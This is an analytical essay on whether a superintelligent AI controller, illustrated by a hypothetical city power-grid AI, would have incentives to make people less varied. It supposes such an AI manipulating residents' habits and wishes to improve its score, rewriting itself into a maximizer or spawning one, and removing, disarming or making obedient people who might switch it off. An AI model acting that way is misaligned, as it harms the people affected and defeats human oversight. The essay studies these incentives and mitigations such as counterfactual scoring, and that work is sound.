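*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects the results, and the lecturer would prevent it if possible, but that can't explain the decision because putting the lecture online doesn't affect who falls ill.

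A path of arrows only shows that an incentive is possible. To find out whether the AI has one, Everitt and colleagues imagine changing the decision's effect on one thing while everything else stays the same. Suppose the AI's best policy is to make electricity cheaper at night, and the city then avoids blackouts on 95% of days. Now imagine that the price still falls, but residents behave as they would have without the discount. If the figure drops to 90%, the AI had an incentive to influence their behaviour. If it stays at 95%, the change in their behaviour was only a side effect. (If the AI has several equally good policies, the figure must change under all of them.)

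The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, which is a serious gap when the AI is superintelligent and has no rival. Such an AI could influence almost anything, and almost anything might slightly affect its objective. For example, a poem could start a riot that brings down a power line. The test would therefore rarely rule out an incentive. A path also doesn't show whether the AI would want residents to behave in more ways or fewer, so we have to look at particular goals to find out.

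### Six goals for a power grid

Suppose an AI runs the city's power grid. It decides how much each power station generates and can influence residents through prices, rules or force. The table applies the causal test to six goals the AI might have.

| The AI's goal | How residents' variety affects it | Which kind of variety reduction would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize the variance of demand | Hurts if total demand swings, helps if differences cancel out | Standardizing each household's use, or removing customers |
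| Keep the grid's frequency within set limits | Hurts only when generators can't keep up | Removing sources of surprise |
| Forecast demand accurately | Hurts | Standardizing habits, if the AI can influence them |
| Maximize output without bound | Mostly irrelevant | Removing actors who hold resources or might interfere |
| Keep many future options open | Hurts if the AI can't predict it, helps if the AI can make use of it | Removing people's independence |
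| Serve residents' own differing wishes | Is part of what the AI is trying to protect | Removing surprises that stop people getting what they want |

The goal of minimizing variance gives the AI a reason to keep households different from one another, although it seems to favor making them the same. Suppose the city has 10,000 households, and each one's demand typically strays from its average by 1 kilowatt. If they vary independently, total demand typically strays by only 100 kilowatts, because most of the changes cancel out. If they all vary together, it strays by 10,000 kilowatts. Ordering everyone to cook dinner at six would therefore defeat the AI's goal. Giving each household a fixed but different dinner time would work better, making each household's day more rigid without making the households alike. Disconnecting everybody would reduce the variance even further, to zero, because demand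 would never change.

An AI that must keep the grid's frequency within limits has less reason to interfere. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand, so demand can change all day as long as the power stations match it. Large, sudden changes cause problems, such as a steelworks switching on a furnace without warning. The AI could close the steelworks, but it could also build a battery or ask for an hour's notice.

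Asking for notice is a way of getting information, and an AI may have an incentive to change something in the world purely to learn more. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates this from the incentive to control something directly. In its fitness tracker example, an agent could gain from changing the tracker's software because that would give it better information, and from changing the user's physical activity because the activity itself matters to the goal. The grid AI might install better meters to learn when people cook, without trying to change their cooking.

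Whether a forecasting goal creates the incentive depends on whether residents see the forecast. If the AI keeps each forecast secret until the day is over, the forecast can't affect demand, and the path in the diagram is broken. If it publishes the forecast, residents may respond. Suppose demand follows one of 16 equally likely patterns, so a secret forecast is right about 6% of the time. If residents follow the published pattern on half of all days and otherwise behave as before, the forecast is right about 53% of the time. The AI could improve on that by publishing the same pattern every day until residents followed it out of habit.

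Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar problem with an AI that recommends posts and gets credit for clicks. It may be easier to predict what emotional users will click on, so the AI could gain by showing posts that upset people. They propose rewarding the AI for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user. For the grid, developers could score each forecast against an estimate of what demand would have been if nobody had seen the forecast. This fails if the estimate includes habits that earlier forecasts created. It would take experiments to find out whether a short-sighted learner, trained only to get its next forecast right, would exploit its influence on those habits.

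### Stopping at "good enough"

An AI with a goal that sounds modest, such as keeping frequency within limits, can't do better than succeed, but it can keep trying to make success slightly more certain, like Bostrom's AI that never stops counting its paperclips. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk by the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water in case there is a leak.

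Suppose the grid AI has a 99.9% chance of keeping frequency within limits tonight, and cancelling a football match would raise that to 99.95%, because everyone would otherwise put the kettle on at half-time. If the AI cares about nothing else, it cancels the match. But if losing the match counts even a hundredth as much as losing control of the frequency, the AI loses 0.01 by cancelling and gains only 0.0005, so it lets the match go ahead. Thorstad argues more generally that agents have several goals and aren't always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. A limited goal is therefore most dangerous when it is the only one. Mickey cared about far more than the cauldron, including whether the workshop flooded and whether anyone died. Developers would struggle to write down everything of that sort, and penalties for side effects are meant to make such a list unnecessary.

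Another approach is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option it expects to be good enough. If the AI needs only a 99% chance of success and can get it with or without the match, it has no reason to prefer either option. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* objected that satisficing leaves this choice undefined, so the result depends on how the AI breaks ties. An AI that picks the option that changes least would let the match go ahead, but one that picks the option that uses less fuel might cancel it.

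A satisficer's incentive to restrict people also depends on its threshold. If the threshold is 99% and the AI can reach only 98% without restricting anyone, it has a reason to cancel the match when doing so would bring it to 99%. A maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest expected utility, has the same reason. A company that sets a very demanding reliability target could therefore bring back the incentive that satisficing was meant to remove.

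*Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer able to modify itself might also find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to reach its target. In a commenter's example, Sally, a satisficer, wants to expect at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows she would take the 9, since that is good enough, so she expects only 8.5 from the game. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expected total to 9 and meet her target.

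Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance, but then she would already be acting like a maximizer in this game. Another commenter replied that an agent already above its threshold has no incentive to change. That seems right, so the argument applies mainly to satisficers that would otherwise fall short. But a satisficer could also meet its target by building a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the target was met. A grid AI that hands the evening peak to such a program may meet its own target and still leave the football unprotected.

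### Uniformity as a by-product

An AI that maximizes output without bound gains from every extra unit of electricity it generates. It doesn't matter to it when residents cook, since it could send any surplus to heaters in a desert. But residents own land and copper that it could use for power stations, and they might try to switch it off. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, it could have reason to remove them no matter how predictable they were.

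The result could be a planet covered in identical power stations, but the AI might not gain anything from the loss of variety. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, it would have an incentive to control the land, while the uniformity might be a side effect. Such side effects can be severe because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell says in a passage quoted in the MIRI talk, when an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the rest to extreme values.

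Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. Their argument covers catastrophe in general, so it gives no particular reason to expect a uniform world. A very capable AI with a badly chosen objective might equally leave a chaotic one.

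A city that an AI has made uniform for stability could look much like one that an AI has filled with power stations to increase output, but the two AIs would act differently if circumstances changed. If a cheap and enormous battery became available, the AI seeking a steady grid would have less reason to restrict anyone, while the AI seeking more output would keep building. If a new kind of tidal generator produced more power but less steadily, the AI seeking output would install it, making the world slightly more varied, and the AI seeking steadiness would turn it down. The familiar story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips is therefore weak support for the claim that controllers have reason to reduce variety, because it shows only that a controller might destroy variety while pursuing something else.

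### Keeping options open

An AI's goal might be to keep as many futures as possible within its reach. Researchers often measure this with empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the later state of the world. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes it as a measure of how many distinct states the agent can reliably steer the world into. An agent whose actions have no effect has an empowerment of zero. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce (*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, 2014).

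Many actions give an agent empowerment only if some of them have different effects. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, which gives it zero empowerment. If one action has a different effect, the agent can choose between two effects, and its empowerment rises to 1 bit.

When chance does play a part, empowerment is the largest value the agent can achieve, by varying how often it takes each action, of

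$$H(S') - H(S'|A)$$

Here S′ is the future state and A is the agent's action. The first term is the entropy of the future state, which is high if the agent can reach many states. The second is the uncertainty about the future state that remains once the action is known. An agent therefore has more empowerment when it can reach many states and less when the outcomes of its actions are noisy.

Suppose the grid AI has eight settings, and each would lead to a different one of eight grid states if residents did nothing unexpected. Its empowerment is then 3 bits. Now suppose the eight states form a ring, and the residents' choices push the result 0, 1, 2 or 3 places around it, with equal probability. The grid can still end up in any of the eight states, but each setting now has four possible results, so the AI's empowerment falls to 3 − 2 = 1 bit. It can get back to 3 bits by stopping the residents'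 choices from affecting the grid, but if it simplifies the grid so that only two states are possible, it can't get above 1 bit. So this AI has reason to suppress the variety that comes from the residents' choices and to preserve the variety that it can produce at will.

It could also get back to 3 bits by watching the residents. If it chooses a setting after learning how far they will push the result, it can correct for them and still bring about any state. More generally, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that an agent that can respond to events as they happen has at least as much empowerment as one that fixes its actions in advance.

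Residents can add to the AI's options too. If 1,000 households reliably turn down their heating when asked, the AI can bring about grid states that its power stations couldn't produce alone. It would lose those options if it removed the households or if they started deciding for themselves. An AI that maximizes empowerment therefore has more reason to make people obedient than to make them identical or get rid of them.

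Experiments show that a controller trying to keep its options open can act as if it preferred stillness. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, simulated a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. The controller received no reward for lifting the pendulum and chose whatever would increase its empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds and then kept it balanced upright, because a small push has the greatest effect there and the most futures remain within reach.

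The simulation had only one agent, and Tiomkin and colleagues leave open whether several agents that each seek empowerment would cooperate or fight. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual formula for empowerment doesn't extend directly to agents that interact. The paper's version also lets an agent care about only some features of the future, so the grid AI's empowerment might not depend on most of what residents do. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent may stay in a fairly small area if it can switch between many states there. The grid AI might find all the options it wants in a room full of switches and ignore the city. Under Tarsney's definition of power, one agent can gain power without another losing any, and he leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

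### Serving what residents want

Developers could instead measure the residents' empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* calculates how many bits of influence a person has, given how a robot behaves, and compares that with the number of bits needed to tell apart the goals the person might have. If a resident might want any of eight evenings, telling them apart takes 3 bits. A curfew that allows only two kinds of evening leaves the resident with 1 bit of influence. An AI whose objective was to preserve all 3 bits would count the curfew as a loss.

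The AI might still restrict some people, because one resident's choices can disrupt another's. If the steelworks keeps blacking out the street, nobody there can be sure of spending the evening as they chose. But the AI would have to count the steelworks' loss as well as its neighbours' gain.

An AI that tries only to satisfy as many wishes as possible is riskier, because it may be able to change what people wish for. Suppose a resident likes to bake at midnight, when keeping a power station running for her is expensive. The AI could supply the power, or it could persuade her to prefer baking at noon. If its score depends on whether she is satisfied at the end of the year, both count as success, and persuasion may cost less. With a million residents, the AI would have reason to make their wishes more alike, even though its goal was to serve people with different wishes.

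The remedy Everitt and colleagues propose for recommending posts could work here too, if developers scored the AI by what residents would have wanted without its influence. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an AI that served only their original wishes would ignore what they had since learned. Developers would need to estimate how each person's wishes would have developed without the AI, which would be hard in a city where it had influenced everyone for years.

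## Whether greater predictive power removes the incentive

An AI that knows on Monday that the city's hauliers will strike on Thursday can fill the shops on Wednesday, so it doesn't need to disband the hauliers. A superintelligent AI would presumably predict people much better than any human ruler has, so it might have much less reason to restrict them. This is an objection to the argument's fourth premise, that reducing variety takes the controller less effort than coping with it.

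### How far foresight can replace restriction

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what a controller gains by observing. They compared a controller that observes a system before it acts with one that acts blind. A hand brake is blind in this sense, because it works in the same way whatever the car is doing. Their result is

$$\Delta H_{\text{observing}} \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C)$$

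The left side is the entropy, in bits, that the observing controller removes from the system. The first term on the right is the most that any blind action could remove. The last term is the information the controller gathers, measured as how much an onlooker could learn about the system's original state, X, from the controller's choice of action, C.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off. If it looks first, it gains 1 bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gains only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. But a controller that could jam the switch in the off position wouldn't need to look.

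*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, compares ear plugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs block sound without measuring it, while the headphones measure incoming sound and play an inverted copy to cancel it. Measuring the sound also allows the headphones to let voices through.

In the city, the blind term covers walls, locks, standard parts and fixed rations. The information term covers meters and forecasts, provided the AI acts on what it learns from them. Suppose demand for food follows one of 16 equally likely patterns, and the AI has a delivery plan for each. A ration could merge the 16 patterns into four.

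| What the AI does | Bits removed blind | Bits of information used | Bits of mismatch left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the same deliveries every day | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Forecasts which group of four patterns will occur | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Imposes the ration and makes no forecast | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Imposes the ration and forecasts which of the four patterns will occur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Forecasts the exact pattern | 0 | 4 | 0 |

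Here, each bit of foresight replaces a bit of restriction. The blind term plays the same role as the granary in the version of Ashby's law that allows for passive buffering.

Foresight isn't always such a good substitute, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on what information can achieve. In one game from the guide, a computer picks a secret string of five binary digits and a player guesses it. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the secret string if it is wrong. A player who sees none of the digits can reduce the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing two digits lets the player reduce it to about 4.6, and seeing all five to zero. Partial foresight helps little in this game because a nearly correct guess has the same result as any other wrong guess.

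Restriction can also make foresight unnecessary. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd define the blind term as the largest reduction a blind action can achieve from any starting distribution. If the AI could confine everyone at home and feed them all the same meal, the blind term would cover all the variety in demand, and the AI could keep the city supplied without learning anything about its residents. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a controller could use prediction instead of restriction, but it doesn't show which would take fewer resources.

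### Comparing the costs

Suppose the AI would have to use 100 units of resources once to standardize the city's diet. This would save the 10 units it uses each period to model what people eat, so it would recover the 100 units after 10 periods. If the AI became so good at prediction that modelling took only 0.1 units per period, recovering them would take 1,000 periods. If varied diets were also worth 0.2 units per period to the AI, standardizing would lose it a net 0.1 units every period, and it would never recover the 100 units.

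The table adds two cases in which better prediction doesn't protect the residents.

| Case | One-off cost | Net saving per period | Periods until it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling is expensive | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Modelling is cheap | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Modelling is cheap and variety has value | 100 | −0.1 | Never |
| Modelling and suppression are both cheap | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Modelling is cheap and variety has value, but surprises still cost 5 a period | 100 | 4.9 | About 20 |

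When modelling takes few resources and variety has no value to the AI, the outcome depends on the AI's patience. If a period is a day, 1,000 periods last less than three years, so an AI that expects to run the city for a century would still standardize. If the AI values each period 1% less than the one before, all its future savings are worth only about 10 units today, so it wouldn't use 100 units to get them. Better prediction alone may therefore only delay the restrictions. A patient AI has a lasting reason to leave people's diets alone if it values their variety more than the resources that modelling uses.

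The AI may also get better at suppression. A superintelligence that can predict people with little effort can probably persuade or police them with little effort too. Suppose the one-time effort of standardizing falls from 100 units to 1, while the effort of modelling falls from 10 units per period to 0.1. Standardizing still takes less total effort than modelling if the AI plans for more than 10 periods, as it did before. There is no obvious reason to expect either kind of effort to fall faster.

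A more capable AI might also aim for tighter tolerances. In one of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller measures a quantity on a grid and corrects the error, so the remaining error is as wide as one grid square. Suppose electricity demand can fall anywhere in a range of 1,024 megawatts. The AI needs 4 bits of information to hold the mismatch between supply and demand within a range of 64 megawatts, and 10 bits to hold it within 1 megawatt. Each halving of the tolerance requires another bit, so if an AI tightens its tolerances as it becomes more capable, people's variety could remain as much of an obstacle as before.

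### Where forecasts fail

In chaotic systems, small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, used chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. A player who measured the ball's position a million times more precisely could predict only eight or nine more bounces.

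Chaos also raises the amount of information a controller needs. Touchette and Lloyd showed that if every action available to a controller lets errors grow, it must gather information at least as fast as the errors grow. If errors grow fivefold per bounce, a controller that could nudge the pinball after each bounce would need at least 2.3 bits of new information each time just to stop its uncertainty from increasing.

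Weather forecasts have improved greatly, but the growth of small errors still limits them. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model whose forecasts remained skilful for 9.1 days. They found that reducing the initial errors in physics-based simulations brought diminishing returns, because very small errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The AI models lacked this rapid growth, apparently because their training data left out small, fast processes. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had about a seventh of the error of a model trained on all the data.

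This somewhat supports the objection, because a controller may be able to improve its forecasts by leaving details out of its model instead of removing them from the world.

The limits of weather prediction are still uncertain. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful predictions up to at least 33 days ahead, more than twice the conventional limit of two weeks. But the weather had already happened, and the researchers had adjusted the starting conditions to improve the predictions. The result shows that good enough starting conditions exist, but not that a forecaster could identify them in advance.

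People may be partly chaotic too. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), chaos in networks of neurons typically limits detailed predictions to less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon diverge from the original. But much behaviour doesn't depend on those details. For example, it can be easy to predict which train a commuter will catch next month, even if the activity of her neurons a second from now is unpredictable.

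AI Impacts suggests that chaos might make people harder to manipulate. But it could also give an AI more reason to restrict them. In the last row of the table of costs, modelling takes almost no resources, but the AI still loses 5 units a period in spoiled food and blackouts from surprises that no model can foresee. Standardizing would then produce a net gain after about 20 periods, even though the AI places some value on variety.

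Controllers often respond to chaos by avoiding or suppressing it. *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that players improve by concentrating on the more predictable parts of the game. A commenter objected that the ball's unpredictability doesn't by itself show how skilled a player could become. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects similarly to the wider argument from chaos, which would seem to rule out human planning as well. It quotes a line it attributes to John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control," and points out that rapid vibration can force a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, to stay upright.

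The pendulum example is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos would stop a superintelligence from getting its way. But the vibration also reduces variety. It replaces a huge range of motions with one, and it works without any information about how the pendulum is moving. Chaos could therefore be a weak limit on an AI's power and still give the AI a strong reason to simplify the world.

### Steering with small pushes

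A controller may not need long forecasts if it can keep correcting a system's course. Because chaotic systems are so sensitive, small corrections can have large effects. Touchette and Lloyd demonstrated this with a simple equation known as the logistic map:

$$x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n)$$

When r is 3.7825, x jumps chaotically between 0 and 1. The controller made small changes to r whenever x came close to 0.736, a value that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. From step 50 to step 150, the controller held x near that value using only measurements of the current state. The instability returned as soon as it was switched off.

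Researchers have proposed steering storms in a similar way. But *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) reports that no study had succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world, and its own method works only over periods too short for chaos to dominate. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) criticizes earlier experiments for treating a single simulation as the truth, even though it ran past the limit of predictability. Pushes that work in such an experiment may fail in the real atmosphere, because nobody knows its course that far ahead.

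Steering also has to continue for as long as the controller wants the result. According to AI Impacts, anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their methods daily as new uncertainties grew. An AI that steered people like this might never need to forbid anything, but would have to watch them constantly.

Small pushes don't necessarily preserve variety. In the logistic map, slight changes to r made x, which had ranged widely, settle near a single value. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) describes a controller that interferes much less. It acts only when it predicts an imminent extreme event, and only on the parts of the flow producing it. The flow remains chaotic, and its ordinary behaviour stays the same.

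An AI that ran the power grid in this way might ask the steelworks to delay its furnace on the one evening a month when running it would cause a blackout. Better predictions would mean fewer false alarms, so the AI could interfere less. The objection is therefore strongest when a controller wants only to prevent rare disasters. If the AI instead wanted every evening to follow a particular pattern, it could use better predictions to choose more effective interventions, and the residents' lives would become more uniform.

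### Opponents who predict back

People, unlike the weather, often respond to predictions about themselves. AI Impacts suggests that markets are anti-inductive, meaning that traders who discover a pattern act on it and may make it disappear. Similarly, smugglers who learn that the AI expects them on the north road will take the south road. The AI could predict this and guard the south road, but smugglers of similar ability could predict that too.

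The smugglers could end this contest by tossing a coin to choose their road. If the AI can guard only one road, and can't observe the toss or see them set out, it will catch them half the time, however intelligent it is. If it walled off the north road and guarded the south one, it would catch them every time, which no improvement in prediction could achieve.

People don't need superhuman intelligence to make their choices unpredictable by flipping a coin, but they do need a reason to. Most residents aren't trying to outwit the AI when they make everyday choices, such as what to have for dinner. Deliberate unpredictability therefore gives the AI more reason to disarm or remove capable opponents, especially other AIs, than to standardize everyone else. The AI in this argument has no rival of comparable power, but it might restrict AI research to stop residents from building one.

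### How well AI systems forecast now

AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters on some tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals still led AI systems by 20 points in a quarterly comparison for the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On September 5th, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth.

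The evidence for parity has some weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with superforecasters' predictions from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem and plans to collect new human predictions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens recent tournament successes to exhibition results. Dominus's *The copier line* (2026) found that none of the forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market prices they received with the questions, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

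Even clear parity would be weak evidence about a superintelligence, because nobody knows how far superforecasters can be surpassed. A 2015 study described by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead. Skill therefore extended the useful range of forecasts fivefold, but that range might soon stop growing or might keep growing for a long time. Dominus's result doesn't settle this. The systems may have failed to beat the market because little more was predictable, or because they weren't good enough to predict it.

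A controller also needs to know what would happen if it acted, and most tournament questions don't test this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year before the article, AI systems did significantly worse on questions about how one event would affect the chance of another. Experts thought the systems were improving but still behind the top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. If storms make restaurants close early and bring down power lines, an AI could correctly predict more blackouts on nights when restaurants close early, even though keeping them open wouldn't prevent blackouts.

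## Whether diversity is worth keeping as a source of information

An AI that can predict people well may still find it worthwhile to standardize them, unless it gains something from their variety, such as information. People who live in different ways notice and invent different things and make different mistakes, and plants and microbes make chemicals that no chemist has thought of. If the AI couldn't produce all of this information by itself, it would lose some of it by simplifying the world.

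*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that differing perspectives are especially useful when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on knowledge of a particular situation. Supplying a city is one such task. A haulier may know that a bridge floods after two days of rain, and a cook may notice that the flour smells odd. In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) describes cognitive diversity as "distributed error detection", because people who understand the world differently can catch errors that none of them would catch alone.

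*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar claim about a single mind. Hunger may draw an animal towards food until it hears a twig crack, and then fear takes over. An animal with only one motive would adapt less well, so the paper predicts that a superintelligence will need multiple values too. But an AI could have many competing values in a world without people, so this argument for variety inside the AI gives little reason to keep variety around it.

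The same paper argues that an AI can't learn much about the world beyond the data it already has just by thinking harder. Someone has to gather more data, and the paper argues that people do this best together, with help from AI and instruments such as satellites, and that no AI could do it alone, however powerful its computers. That is plausible for current AI, which learned most of what it knows from human writing. But a superintelligent AI with no rival could build laboratories and send out robots, and it is less clear why those wouldn't be enough.

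The AI might also create its own diversity. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI trained on scientific papers may repeat their consensus even when it is wrong. It recommends building AI scientists with different training data, learning methods and starting assumptions, along with critics that attack their conclusions. If this works, a controller would need human disagreement less. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. A model can't perfectly reproduce the information it learned from, so as models learn from the output of earlier models, rare facts can disappear and the range of output can narrow. An AI that ran its own experiments would have less of this problem, since it would keep getting new data from the world.

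### What an observation is worth

Information helps a decision-maker only if it might change a decision. The value of an observation is the expected result of the best choice after making it, minus the expected result of the best choice without it:

$$\text{Value} = E_o\left[\max_a E(U \mid a, o)\right] - \max_a E(U \mid a)$$

Here *a* is an act, *o* is what the AI might observe, and *U* measures how well things turn out by the AI's own standards.

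Suppose the city's AI must plant either wheat or barley. Wheat yields 100 units, or nothing if blight strikes, which has a 20% chance. Barley always yields 70. Without more information, the AI plants wheat and expects 80 units. If an old farmer could tell it for certain whether blight was coming, it would plant barley in the blight years and expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94 units. Her knowledge is therefore worth 14 units a year, and the AI has no reason to use more than that to obtain it. If her strongest warning would only raise the chance of blight to 25%, the AI would still expect 75 units from wheat and plant it anyway, so the warning would be worth nothing.

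Extra sources soon add very little. Suppose residents estimate tomorrow's demand for bread, and the AI delivers the average of their estimates. Its loss is the square of its error, so an error of 10 tonnes means a loss of 100 units. If each resident is typically wrong by 10 tonnes, and their errors are independent, the expected loss with *n* residents is 100/*n*.

| Number of residents | Expected loss | Gain from the last resident added |
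|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 |

The second resident adds 50 units and the tenth adds 1.1. Everyone else in the city could together add at most 10 more. If the AI had to use 2 units to consult each resident, it would stop after the seventh.

A source with different faults is much more useful. Suppose the residents all read the same newspaper, and its mistakes account for half of each person's expected squared error. Averaging can't remove that half, so the average of nine readers' estimates has an expected loss of 55.6 units, and adding a tenth reader reduces it by only 0.6. If the AI instead added someone who had never seen the newspaper, and whose errors were just as large but unrelated to the others', the loss would fall by about 20 units, provided the AI gave her estimate the right weight.

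An AI that wants information therefore has reason to keep people different from one another, because people who all make the same mistakes are hardly more useful than one of them. It has much less reason to keep many of each kind. A city involves many questions, and different people are good at answering different ones, so the number of people worth keeping for information could be well above seven but still well below a million.

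### Musk's curious AI

In these examples, the AI uses information to achieve some other goal. If it wanted knowledge for its own sake, it might keep even people who never improved its decisions. Elon Musk proposed making AI safe in roughly this way when he presented his company xAI in July 2023. He said a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* Musk thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

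Musk expanded on this in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if an AI eliminated humanity, it could make only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and would lose the information associated with people, including how they might develop in future. The extra robots are like the bread example, in which one more source of the same kind adds almost nothing. Musk wanted AI to value the variety of intelligence as well as the total amount.

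Musk repeated the argument that October in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that a curious AI would see human civilization as a valuable sample of evolution. He said it would treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching them from a distance instead of actively ruling them. He doesn't expect people to stay in control of an AI far more intelligent than they are.

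Patel objected that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into, and suggested that it could make a million varieties of robot. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly asked why the AI wouldn't vary its robots if identical ones are dull. Musk had compared people with rocks and identical robots, but an AI trying to make the world as interesting as possible would compare people with the most interesting use it could find for the same matter, which is a much harder comparison for people to win.

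### What curiosity would do to people

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually ends badly for the flies. Scientists have also made colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Alexander wrote that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or might decide after a thousand years of studying people that lizard-people would be more interesting.

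Alexander also doubted that developers could give an AI the kind of curiosity they had in mind. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that explored ruins and icy moons during training might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since there would then be no atoms left to locate. Another might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would make the world more complicated.

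Curiosity gives the AI a reason to reduce variety if its goal is to leave nothing unknown. Suppose the city has 10 bits of variety and the AI has learned 6 of them. An AI that wants to increase the number of bits it knows should study the other 4 and leave the city alone, but one that wants to leave nothing unknown could remove those 4 bits instead. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of xAI's stated mission to understand the universe. He notes that an AI could make the universe easier to understand, mostly in ways people wouldn't want.

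An AI that sought out only what it couldn't predict might ignore people altogether. A screen of 1,000 pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, has an entropy of 1,000 bits per picture, compared with at most 10 bits for the city. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated a small version of this problem, known as the noisy TV problem, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). The researchers rewarded simulated agents for seeing things they had failed to predict, which usually encourages exploration. When the researchers put a television in a maze and gave an agent the remote control, it could keep earning rewards by changing the channel, and it learned to reach the goal of the maze much more slowly.

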